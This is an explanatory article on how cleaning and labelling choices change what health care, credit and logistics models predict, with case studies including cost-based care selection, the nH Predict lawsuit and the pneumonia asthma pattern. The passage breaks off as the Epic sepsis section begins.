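# How data cleaning and labelling choices set the goals of predictive models in health care, credit and logistics

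## How cleaning and labelling decide what a model learns

Predictive models use existing records to estimate something unknown. A hospital might estimate the chance that a patient will return within a month, a lender the chance that an applicant will repay, and a delivery company the length of tomorrow's trips. Organisations in health care, lending and logistics often use their own past records to train domain models, which are models for one line of business. The standard method is supervised learning, in which a program adjusts its internal settings until its predictions are close to the known outcomes of a large set of past cases.

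Business records are rarely ready to train a model on. A delivery company's database may hold cancelled trips, duplicates, records from a van whose tracker ran all night, several spellings of one depot, and two or three columns that could each be used to measure how long a delivery took. So before training, someone cleans the data by deciding which rows to drop and which categories to merge. Someone also chooses the column the model will predict, which is part of labelling. Each of these decisions changes what the trained model estimates, and this can be shown with a short piece of algebra.

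### From raw records to training data

Each training record pairs inputs (the depot, the distance, the hour) with a label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. The target variable is the quantity chosen as the label for the whole project. If the target variable is "minutes from depot to door", the label for one trip might be 34 minutes. In their machine learning textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) treat creating such variables as measurement and stress that any measurement procedure involves human choices.

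Organisations often have no direct record of what they care about, so they use a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for it. A hospital cannot look up the quality of its care, for example, so it may count readmissions instead (*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, 2025). Hardt and Recht imagine an employer who equates productivity with the hours an applicant will work over the next five years, and who can estimate those hours perfectly. The employer's rule still marks down anyone likely to take the parental leave that the company offers, and more accurate estimates could not fix this because they are already perfect.

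For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) asked fifteen data scientists in education and health care how they choose the variable a model predicts. One set out to predict complications of diabetes and started with a cardiovascular outcome. It was hard to predict, so the data scientist switched to a measure of kidney function, which was closely related to the biomarkers already in the data. Another would go ahead with a project only if the model reached 0.7 on a common accuracy scale, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Participants were more flexible about whether a variable measured the right thing, and compromised on this to make projects simpler or cheaper. They mostly understood what they were giving up. The diabetes project was meant to demonstrate a method, and the data scientist would have worried more about the switch if the model were for use in a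 clinic.

After the labels are chosen, exclusion rules remove some records before training. Fracarolli and Riezler (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard to Beat*, forecast the next day's answers on a questionnaire that doctors fill in daily for intensive-care patients in Mannheim. They kept only pairs of consecutive days with at least four completed items on each, which left 2,789 of 3,736 stays. Patients with only one questionnaire day therefore cannot appear in the data. They also merged categories, replacing several recorded categories with one broader category. The doctors had separated suspected from confirmed infection at a body site, but the prepared data contain only "present" or "absent". This simplification is sensible, but no model trained on the result can forecast a suspicion turning into a confirmation.

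The most familiar exclusion rules remove outliers, records whose values lie far from the rest by some stated rule, whether they are errors or true rare events. NIST's *What are outliers in the data?*, a page of the US standards agency's statistics handbook, leaves the analyst to decide what distance counts as abnormal. A common choice is three standard deviations from the mean, where the standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average. An edge case is a rare but real situation in which a wrong prediction can do serious harm. Some outliers are edge cases and others are typing errors, and an analyst cannot tell which from the size of the number alone.

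### What training estimates

Suppose a model must guess one number *m* for an unknown outcome *Y*, and the penalty is the square of the miss. Shalizi (2024), in *Regression*, a textbook chapter, shows that the expected penalty splits into two parts:

(E[*Y*] − *m*)² + Var[*Y*]

Here E[*Y*] is the average of *Y* and Var[*Y*] is its variance, the square of the standard deviation. Only the first part depends on the guess *m*, and it is zero when *m* equals the average. If the model also has inputs *X*, the same argument applies separately at each value of *X*, so the best prediction is E[*Y* | *X*] (read "*Y* given *X*"), the average outcome among cases with those inputs. When *X* takes only a few values, one can estimate this by averaging the recorded outcomes for each value. More complex models do something similar and also estimate the average for inputs that fall between those in the records.

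The argument works for any column of numbers and any collection of rows. So write *Y′* for the label actually used, *g*(*X*) for the inputs after merging, and *K* = 1 for a record that survived the exclusion rules. Training with squared error then estimates

E[ *Y′* | *g*(*X*), *K* = 1 ]

which is the average label among kept records that look alike after merging. What the organisation wanted was

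E[ *Y* | *X* ]

the average true outcome among everyone with the same original inputs.

*Y′*, *g* and *K* are separate choices, and a mistake in any one of them can change what the model estimates even when the other two are right. If the only problem is the wrong label column, the model estimates E[*Y′* | *X*]. If the only problem is missing records, it estimates E[*Y* | *X*, *K* = 1], which matches the goal only where the missing records had, on average, the same outcomes as the kept ones with the same inputs. If the only problem is merged inputs, it estimates E[*Y* | *g*(*X*)], a single average for groups that may differ a great deal. More data of the same kind does not help, because it brings the model closer to whichever of these it is estimating, and that still differs from the goal by as much as before. Other penalties target other summaries (absolute error targets the median, for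 instance), but the same three substitutions apply.

### Two invented examples

Both of these are made up, with numbers picked for easy arithmetic.

Suppose a delivery company has records of 1,000 trips. Of these, 990 were ordinary trips that took 30 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 5. On the other 10, the van broke down and the trip took 300 minutes. The overall mean is 32.7 minutes and the standard deviation is about 27.3, so a three-standard-deviation rule deletes trips longer than roughly 115 minutes. This removes every breakdown and keeps all the ordinary trips of typical length. A model trained on the remaining records learns that trips take 30 minutes. Even if the records include each van's service history, the model can't learn from them that neglected vans are more likely to break down, because no breakdowns remain. The rule changed only *K*; the label and the inputs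 are still what the company wanted.

The rule removes breakdowns only when they are rare. If 100 of the 1,000 trips had been breakdowns, they would have raised the mean and standard deviation so much that the cut-off landed just above 300 minutes, and the rule would have kept every breakdown. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) warns that outliers distort the mean and standard deviation used to find them. It recommends instead a rule that measures the width of the middle half of the data and removes anything more than one and a half widths beyond either end. If ordinary trip times followed a bell curve, that rule would cut at about 44 minutes, so it too would delete the breakdowns, along with half a dozen ordinary trips.

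Deleting the 300-minute trips may be right. If drivers forgot to log off, those times are errors, and the cleaned average is the better one. Even if the trips were real breakdowns, a planner who wants the length of an uneventful trip should leave them out. But the 30-minute average becomes a problem when someone uses it to promise arrival times or decide how many spare vans to keep.

In the other example, which concerns merging, a carrier handles 900 ordinary parcels, of which 9 (1%) arrive damaged, and 100 parcels containing batteries, of which 10 (10%) do. Someone tidying the product codes merges the two classes into "general goods". This changes only *g*, as no records are lost and the labels are still correct. The merged class has 19 damaged parcels in 1,000. Damage is coded as 1 and safe arrival as 0, so the average is the damage rate, and the model now gives every parcel a risk of 1.9%.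 That is nearly double the true risk for ordinary parcels and less than a fifth of the true risk for batteries. If the carrier gives special handling to anything above 5%, no battery parcel gets it.

### Why the test score looks fine

Developers usually check a model by setting aside part of the data before training and scoring the model on that part. As Hardt and Recht describe it, testing measures performance on fresh data "from the very same process" that produced the training data. When that process includes the cleaning and the labelling, the test data are cleaned and labelled in the same way, so the test measures how well the model estimates E[*Y′* | *g*(*X*), *K* = 1].

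In the delivery company example, one model, trained without breakdowns, always predicts 30 minutes, and another always predicts 32.7. On cleaned test data, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 5.0 minutes for the first model and about 5.7 for the second. On all 1,000 trips, the second model is slightly more accurate, with a typical error of about 27.3 minutes against 27.5. Both errors on the full data look very large, and a manager could easily take that as a reason to clean the test set.

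The parcel model passes a stricter check called calibration, which is agreement between predicted and actual outcomes among cases given the same score. Of the 1,000 parcels scored at 1.9%, 19 arrived damaged, so the model is perfectly calibrated. Splitting the result by battery content would expose the problem, but the merged test data no longer include that column.

The way test data is prepared can change a model's score. In the Mannheim data, preparation turns one answer of "no organ dysfunction" into many zero entries. A forecast that simply copies yesterday's form is right on 96.19% of all entries, but on only 94.04% of those entered by a clinician. Fracarolli and Riezler consider the filled-in version defensible because the zeros are logically correct, but they want researchers to state which population they mean instead of inheriting it from a default. In *Embeddings based Anomaly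 Detection for Cleaning Global Crop Type Reference Datasets* (2026), cleaning only the test labels raised the score of an unchanged crop-mapping model in every region. The higher score is more accurate if the cleaned labels were mistakes, but it overstates the model's performance if they were merely hard cases, and the rise alone doesn't show which they were.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, describe a study on predicting autism that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose, and then drew conclusions about the general population. Leaving out these cases likely made the model look more accurate than it would be in that population. Kapoor and Narayanan class this as a form of leakage, their term for flaws in preparing data that usually inflate a model's measured performance.

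Rare cases are easy to miss even when they stay in the test set. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) applied three error-detection methods to 870,514 app records, and all three flagged the same 7,598 labels as suspect. Deleting those records or flipping their labels did not improve the overall score. They make up less than 1% of the data, too few to shift an average over 261,155 test apps, and the test set has the same errors as the training set because both came from one collection process. The suspect labels showed up only in a separate analysis of that group.

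Rules that depend on the outcome are also impossible to apply when the model is in use. *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (2025), a study of clinical models, defines validation bias as the gap between a model's performance in use and its performance in testing. The gap is zero when testers and users handle missing values in the same way. A rule that deletes trips over 115 minutes can't meet the equivalent condition. Testers can use it to drop breakdowns, but dispatchers don't know on the morning of a trip how long it will take.

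Sometimes people notice a problem that a model's accuracy score does not reveal. Guerdan and colleagues interviewed a data scientist whose model predicted coeliac test results with good accuracy. Then it became clear that the patients with test results had already looked ill to a doctor, while the model was meant for everyone who came to the clinic. The team found no workaround and dropped the project.

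### What would count as evidence

Evidence that a labelling choice embedded a goal must include cases where the label differs from the wanted outcome and the model's predictions match the label. Finding such cases requires measuring the wanted outcome separately, at least for a sample. The use of a proxy is not enough evidence, since so many projects use one. Project notes or interviews are better evidence than the model's outputs of whether anybody examined the goal. In the diabetes project, for example, the developer had thought about the substituted target and accepted it.

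When the true outcome cannot be observed, Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, offers a partial substitute for checking predictions against it. The evaluator names an outcome the model should not predict, such as race, and one or more legitimate outcomes. The test recalibrates the model's scores separately for each outcome, computes the prediction error for each record, and checks whether the model predicts the legitimate outcomes better. Coston applied it to a law-school model trained to predict first-year grades. The model passed for gender but failed for race. Its scores had a correlation of 0.39 with race and 0.22 with the grades it was trained on. A failure is inconclusive because the sample may be too small, and in this case 93% of the records were of white students. The test also requires the evaluator to suspect the right unwanted outcome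 beforehand.

Showing that cleaning erased an edge case requires evidence from the raw data that a rule removed the records and that those records described real events. Sorting new records by how closely they resemble a model's development data can show where the model is weak. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) did this for several hospitals. At one of them, prediction error rose gradually as the records became less familiar, then jumped in the least familiar tenth. This does not show that cleaning caused the weakness, because the original data may never have contained such records. A model can also miss rare outcomes for reasons unrelated to cleaning. One person interviewed by Guerdan and colleagues built an essay grader that almost never gave the top mark, and the cause was the accuracy measure the team had adopted.

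The effect of the rule can be tested directly by training the model with and without it, then scoring both versions on the rare cases it would have removed. If the version trained on all the data does better on those cases, the rule made the model worse at handling them. Ten breakdowns may be too few to learn from, in which case both versions would do equally badly, and the rule's only effect would be to remove the cases that could reveal this weakness.

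## Health care spending used as a measure of illness

Outsiders can seldom check whether a commercial model predicts what its buyers wanted, because the seller usually keeps the label, the predictions or the later outcomes private. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had all three for a model that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The model predicted medical bills accurately for both Black and white patients. But the health systems wanted to find the sickest patients, and Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

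### The care programme and its score

High-risk care management programmes give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. The programmes are expensive, so health systems ration places. Ideally, health systems would rank patients by how much each would benefit, but that requires estimating what would happen to the same person with and without the programme. Instead, they assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and developers build models to predict need. The industry estimates that tools of this kind are applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

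The study took place at a large academic hospital, which automatically identified patients for enrolment if their score was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who saw extra information from the patients' records and considered whether the programme would help. Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as white and no other race, using records from 2013 to 2015. All had insurance, mostly commercial.

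The model's inputs were one year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. The developers left race out. The label (*Y′* in the earlier notation) was the patient's total medical cost in the following year, used in place of illness (*Y*). The data included very sick patients, so the problem was in the label.

### Equal costs at unequal levels of illness

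At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. This count includes only diagnosed conditions, and Black patients in the sample made fewer outpatient visits (4.31 a year, against 4.94). If that led doctors to miss more of their illnesses, the true gap was larger. Obermeyer and colleagues also compared laboratory results and vital signs, which measure the severity of illness. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, worse diabetes, worse kidney function, more severe anaemia and higher cholesterol. The gap was 5.7 mmHg in systolic blood pressure and 0.6 percentage points in HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months. Earlier research links differences of that size to differences in mortality of 7.6% and 30% respectively.

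To estimate how this affected enrolment, the researchers simulated a score without the health gap. They compared the white patient just above the threshold with the Black patient just below it, swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated this until the patients at the threshold were equally ill. The Black share of patients whom the hospital would enrol automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A retrained model should not be expected to reach 46.5%, because the simulation used illnesses that doctors had recorded, which a model would have to predict.

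Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of the automatic group, so a simple check of representation would not have revealed the problem. The score might even have seemed to favour them.

The usual check of a model's accuracy would not have revealed the problem either, because the score was well calibrated for cost in both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

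Black patients cost less than white patients who were equally ill. The difference was $1,801 a year after controlling for the number of chronic conditions and $1,144 after controlling for the specific illnesses. Average spending was still higher for Black patients ($8,442 against $7,540), who had more active illnesses (1.90 against 1.20). Black patients had lower spending on specialists and inpatient surgery and higher spending on emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health." Predicting costs accurately produces this kind of bias wherever one group costs less than another at the same level of illness.

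"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" does not test why spending was lower for Black patients than for equally sick White patients, but it cites earlier research on possible causes. Poverty makes care harder to reach, even for people with insurance, because of travel, work and childcare. Race may also have a direct effect, through discrimination or lost trust. In one trial, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the preventive care they were offered.

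### Retraining on three labels

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. None used race as an input. The researchers trained the models on a random two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The table shows what share of each outcome came from patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

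| Label used in training | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models predicted all three outcomes reasonably well, and Obermeyer and colleagues emphasise that they performed similarly. But the share of Black patients in the top group was nearly twice as high with the chronic-conditions model as with the cost model. A team comparing these models on accuracy alone might have thought the choice of label hardly mattered.

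Each model did best on the outcome it was trained to predict. The patients selected by the model trained on chronic conditions accounted for about 40% more of the chronic illness, and about a quarter less of the spending, than those selected by the model trained on total cost. A hospital that wants to find its most expensive patients would therefore find them less accurately if it switched to predicting chronic conditions, so the argument for switching depends heavily on the programme's purpose.

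Label choice bias is the error that comes from accurately predicting one outcome when another was wanted. Obermeyer and colleagues test for it by comparing the highest-ranked patients from two models that differ only in their label. If the share of Black patients differs between the two groups, the choice of label has affected who gets help. The test does not show which label is better, because that depends on what the programme is for.

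Doctors decided on most of the patients the score flagged, so they could in principle have corrected it, but they corrected very little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. When the researchers kept the enrolment rate at each score but picked patients at random, the share was 18.3%, and by their own test the difference could easily be chance (*P* = 0.83). Enrolling the same number of patients at each score, but choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions, would have raised the share to 26.9%. Ignoring the original score and enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised it to 29.2%. That group would also have accounted for 7.6% of all active chronic conditions, compared with 3.3% for the real enrollees.

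The simulations left out some factors that affected real enrolment, such as which practice a patient attended and whether they lived in a nursing home. Some of the shortfall may come from these factors rather than from the doctors' judgement.

### The case for predicting cost

The manufacturer had reasons to predict cost. The programmes are partly meant to reduce costs, and the patients who will cost the most plausibly have the most to gain. Insurers already record costs in detail, whereas health has no single agreed measure. Cost was also the industry's standard label. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies built similar models.

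Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting total costs was a reasonable choice. Their main objection is that, according to the evidence, the programmes do not reduce all kinds of costs. They mainly prevent sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, while increasing spending on primary care and help at home. Even a health system interested only in its budget therefore has a reason to predict avoidable costs instead of total costs. Changing only the label in this way would have raised the Black share of the top group from 14.1% to 21.0%.

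The industry had discussed cost, measured it and settled on it as the goal, but seems not to have examined whether a dollar of spending meant the same thing for Black and white patients. The study connects this to research on "problem formulation", the work of turning a vague aim into a variable that a dataset can supply. Inside a firm, this work may involve a chain of proxies.

After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on national data covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and got the same result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the sample, inputs and training process the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.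 Because only the label changed, this is strong evidence that the label caused most of the gap, and it suggests that the repair did not require new statistical methods. The 2019 paper reports that the researchers and the company planned to put better labels into a later version of the product, but not that they had done so.

It is harder to establish whether health systems still rank patients by predicted cost. Coots, Linn and colleagues review seven disputed health care algorithms in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* and call cost prediction "a common strategy". Their source is the 2019 study, whose patient data end in 2015, so the remark is weak evidence of current practice.

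The review shows that disputes over labels go well beyond cost. The Framingham score, an early heart-risk tool, predicted coronary heart disease but not heart failure, which is more common among Black Americans. Its successors covered more conditions, and the American Heart Association's recent PREVENT equations include heart failure. In lung cancer screening, some models predict how many years of life a scan would add. Critics worry that these predictions partly reflect Black Americans' shorter average lifespans, which result from factors such as income and geography that have nothing to do with the benefit of a scan.

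### Why more inputs can make things worse

*A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) generalises the lesson of the 2019 study by setting out when a proxy can stand in for the true outcome in a check of fairness between groups. The condition depends on whether the proxy is an effect or a cause of that outcome. Spending is an effect of illness, and a proxy of this kind is unbiased if group membership provides no further information about it once the true outcome is known. Spending fails this condition because race still predicts spending among equally ill patients. If the proxy instead causes the outcome, group membership must provide no further information about the outcome once the proxy is known.

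If a downstream label is unbiased, a model that is unequally calibrated for two groups on the label is also unequally calibrated on the true outcome. If the label is biased, then under some further assumptions, a model that is equally well calibrated for both groups on the label must be unequally calibrated on the true outcome.

Mhasawade and colleagues tested this on synthetic records that Obermeyer and colleagues had released, which imitate the real ones without exposing patients. They first trained a cost model without race as an input. At the same score, white patients cost more and Black patients had more chronic conditions. A developer who looked only at cost might add race to the inputs, a standard remedy when a model fits one group badly. Adding race evened out the costs at the 55th percentile but widened the gap in chronic conditions, probably because the model could now learn directly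 that Black patients cost less, and so gave them lower scores.

The method can expose a biased label only if at least one other label is unbiased. Mhasawade and colleagues assume that the count of chronic conditions is unbiased, but this is only roughly true if doctors miss more illnesses in Black patients.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, showed that the problem can arise with any input, not just race. An extra input can worsen predictions of the outcome behind the label, even when it improves predictions of the label itself. Data scientists usually assume that extra inputs do no harm, which is true only for predicting the label.

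Suppose one model predicts the proxy *Y′* from inputs *X*, and a larger model also uses an extra input *Z*. Call their predictions *P* = E[*Y′* | *X*] and *Q* = E[*Y′* | *X*, *Z*]. The result of Zanger-Tishler and colleagues can be written as the difference between the two models' average squared errors on the true outcome *Y*:

E[(*Q* − *Y*)²] − E[(*P* − *Y*)²] = E[(*Q* − *P*)²] − 2 E[Cov(*Q*, *Y* | *X*)]

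A positive difference means that the larger model is worse. The first term on the right is the average squared change in the predictions from adding *Z*, so it is never negative. The second contains the covariance between the larger model's predictions and the true outcome among cases with the same *X*, which measures whether *Z* moves predictions in the right direction. If the label is the true outcome, the covariance term is twice the first term, so adding *Z* either helps or makes no difference. If *Z* affects only the proxy, the covariance is zero and the larger model is worse by the whole of the first term. If *Z* moves predictions in the wrong direction, the larger model is worse by more than the first term.

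Two patients can have the same illnesses but different medical bills, for example because one lives beside a specialist clinic. Past spending helps a cost model correctly predict that the patient with larger bills will cost more next year. But it may not help predict which patient will be sicker, and if it doesn't, using it makes a ranking by illness worse.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used the same synthetic health data to compare two models that predicted cost. The larger model had 150 inputs. The smaller one had 128, all measures of current health, and left out past spending, age, sex and race. They counted how many patients each model would enrol who went on to have at least three chronic diseases in the following year. At every programme size, the smaller model found more of these patients and also enrolled more Black patients. A hospital that can only train its model to predict cost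 could therefore choose patients better by dropping some inputs, although Obermeyer and colleagues' remedy of changing the label deals with the cause.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give a rule for when to drop an input from a model trained on a proxy. When the input enters the model linearly, the model without it is guaranteed to do better if, among people alike on the other inputs, the input rises with the proxy and falls with the true outcome, or the reverse. Analysts can calculate the input's relationship with the proxy from the data, but the true outcome is usually missing. They recommend measuring it for a small sample, or testing a range of plausible assumptions about it.

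Earlier methods mostly adjusted the model or its thresholds, but later work has also looked for bias in the data before anyone chooses a model. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) proposed AEquity, a metric for finding and correcting problems in health care datasets. It is based on learning curves, which track how a model improves as it trains on more records.

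### Reported pain instead of a radiologist's grade

Like spending, which is an administrative record, an expert's judgement can be a flawed label for illness. *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (Pierson, Cutler and colleagues, 2021) examines one such case. Radiologists grade knee X-rays for the severity of arthritis, but Black patients report more pain than white patients with the same grade. Either the extra pain comes from outside the knee or the grades miss something inside it. Pierson and colleagues trained a model to predict patients' reported pain from the X-ray alone, rather than to reproduce the radiologists' grades. The model's predictions accounted for more of the racial gap in pain than the grades did, which suggests that some of the cause was visible in the X-rays.

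Self-reported pain is a noisy label because people describe similar pain differently, but it is closer to what a patient wants treated. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite this study and the 2019 one as evidence that training on the true outcome, where feasible, can reduce racial inequity and improve performance at the same time.

### Predicted length of stay and the nH Predict lawsuit

What a model predicts can also affect how long care lasts. nH Predict is a tool built by naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group. Potter (2026), a critic of the insurance industry, writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the tool compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need. Families of two people who had held UnitedHealthcare's Medicare Advantage plans,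 a private form of the federal insurance for older Americans, sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

The plaintiffs allege that the companies used nH Predict to deny coverage in violation of the insurance agreements. Chipman and Graham (2026), in *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, explain that the dispute depends on plan documents that promised that clinicians would make the decisions. UnitedHealth's side denies the central allegation. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, said that the tool does not make coverage determinations, according to Becker's in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage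 denial case*.

The most quoted allegation is that the tool has a 90% error rate. The complaint bases this on the share of denials that patients reversed on appeal, but it also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The others may have had weaker cases or may not have known how to appeal, so the reversal rate is weak evidence of how many of their denials were wrong. Reversal is common throughout Medicare Advantage. Potter notes that in 2023 patients appealed about 12% of denied requests for prior approval, and insurers overturned more than 80% of the denials that were appealed. A high reversal rate therefore does not distinguish nH Predict from the rest of Medicare Advantage, though it is still a reason for concern about the denials.

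Potter also reports that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If so, actual stays would be close to the predictions partly because staff made them so, and comparing the two would be a poor test of the tool.

The judge dismissed part of the case in February 2025 and let the rest proceed. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents, granting the plaintiffs' requests fully or partly in six of seven categories (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). That ruling (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026) still calls the case a "putative" class action, meaning that the judge had not yet approved it as one. In May the court reset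 the deadlines for evidence and class certification. By August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a defence based on the rates it files with regulators (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). The court had not yet ruled on whether the allegations were true.

None of these public accounts explains how naviHealth prepared its training data. The important question is why each recorded stay ended. The patient may have recovered, died or returned to hospital, or an insurer may have stopped paying. If many of the six million stays ended because insurers stopped paying, a model trained on them would predict how long insurers used to pay, much as the hospital's model predicted spending. It is also not public whether the company excluded stays that ended in death or readmission, whether it merged diagnoses, or whether stays that staff had managed towards the tool's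 predictions went back into the database. The court-ordered documents may answer some of these questions for the plaintiffs, but they will not automatically become public.

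## Hospital predictions trained on records of treatment: pneumonia and sepsis

Hospital staff influence deaths and recorded diagnoses, though less obviously than they influence medical bills. Whether a patient dies depends partly on the treatment the staff chose, and sepsis appears in a patient's records only if somebody suspected it and wrote it down. A model trained on these labels therefore learns to predict a mixture of the patient's illness and the hospital's response.

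Take pneumonia. Let *A* = 1 for patients whom staff sent to intensive care and *A* = 0 for patients they sent home, and let *Y*₁ and *Y*₀ stand for whether a patient would die in each case. The records hold only the outcome of the choice the staff actually made, so a model of recorded deaths estimates

P(*A* = 1 | *X*) · E[*Y*₁ | *X*, *A* = 1] + P(*A* = 0 | *X*) · E[*Y*₀ | *X*, *A* = 0]

A doctor deciding whether it is safe to send a patient home needs E[*Y*₀ | *X*], the risk of death at home for patients with the same recorded characteristics. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of some group would die at home and 5% would die in intensive care, and that staff send 95 of every 100 to intensive care. If the other five go home and are typical of the group, about 6% of the group die. The group looks safe in the records because staff recognized the danger and sent most of its members to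 intensive care.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers from several institutions trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks, whose many internal settings are hard to interpret, were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input one weight. AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a model scores a random patient who had the outcome higher than a random patient who did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain why the team still refused to try the neural networks on patients.

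Another method in the project produced readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The team showed this to its doctors, who consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia but thought the pattern was probably real, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an AAAS talk abstract. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds in the slides *Transparent ML* that people with asthma often seek care sooner. The 2015 paper gives no count of asthma patients in intensive care, so this explanation rests on the doctors' knowledge of their own practice.

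The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern, and a hospital that used them for admissions might have sent people with asthma home. The team knew several ways to fix that, but it couldn't look for other patterns of the same kind. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, the networks would have learned that pregnancy is protective. The team went ahead only with models it could read. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but a person could change the weight on asthma from negative to positive.

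Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a newer kind of readable model. It has the form

*g*(E[*Y*]) = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

where *g* converts a probability into a risk score (the logarithm of the odds) and β₀ is a baseline. Each *f*ⱼ is a curve for one input, such as age, and each *f*ᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of inputs. A doctor can look at every curve and see how much it adds to a patient's score. The data covered 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and random forests (0.846), a method that is much harder to read.

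The asthma curve again showed lower risk, as did the curves for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care, though they say this needs investigation.

From the heart-rate curve, it appeared that whoever prepared the data had merged "normal" and "not measured" into a single code. The recorded rate was zero for 91% of patients, and no patient had a rate between 40 and 120. Caruana and colleagues therefore could not say what risk the model should predict for a heart rate of 80.

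### Why deleting the asthma column is not enough

Deleting the asthma column and retraining the model would change its inputs but not its label. The data would still include the asthma patients, with their good outcomes, and related columns such as wheezing and chronic lung disease. Caruana and colleagues warn that removing an input and retraining shifts the curves for correlated inputs. Some of the misleading reduction in predicted risk would probably move to wheezing, where it would be harder to recognise. Patients whose asthma left no other trace in the data would get roughly average scores, although their risk without hospital care is well above average.

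The other retraining options also have drawbacks. Dropping asthma patients from the training data is an exclusion rule, and the model would learn nothing about them. Relabelling every asthma patient as a death would raise their scores but confuse needing intensive care with dying.

Caruana and colleagues prefer to edit the trained model. Each curve averages zero across the training patients, so an editor can flatten the asthma curve without shifting the average prediction or disturbing the other curves. But a flat curve means that asthma makes no difference, which the doctors thought was wrong. The editor can instead redraw the curve so that asthma raises the score. How far to raise it is a matter of medical judgement, because the data contain little evidence of what happens to people with asthma who stay at home, and a trial that sent them home to find out would be unethical.

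The pattern is an error only for some uses. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) says that the unrepaired model is good for health insurers, who want to know how many patients will die under the care they usually get. The label set this prediction as the goal of a project meant to guide admissions. People examined that goal before any patient depended on it, because a less accurate model was easier to read. The label also hid a high-risk group, which a search for deleted records would miss because every asthma patient was in the data with a correct label.

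### How Epic defined sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages organs. It contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to more than half of US hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model scores every inpatient from 0 to 100 several times an hour and warns staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

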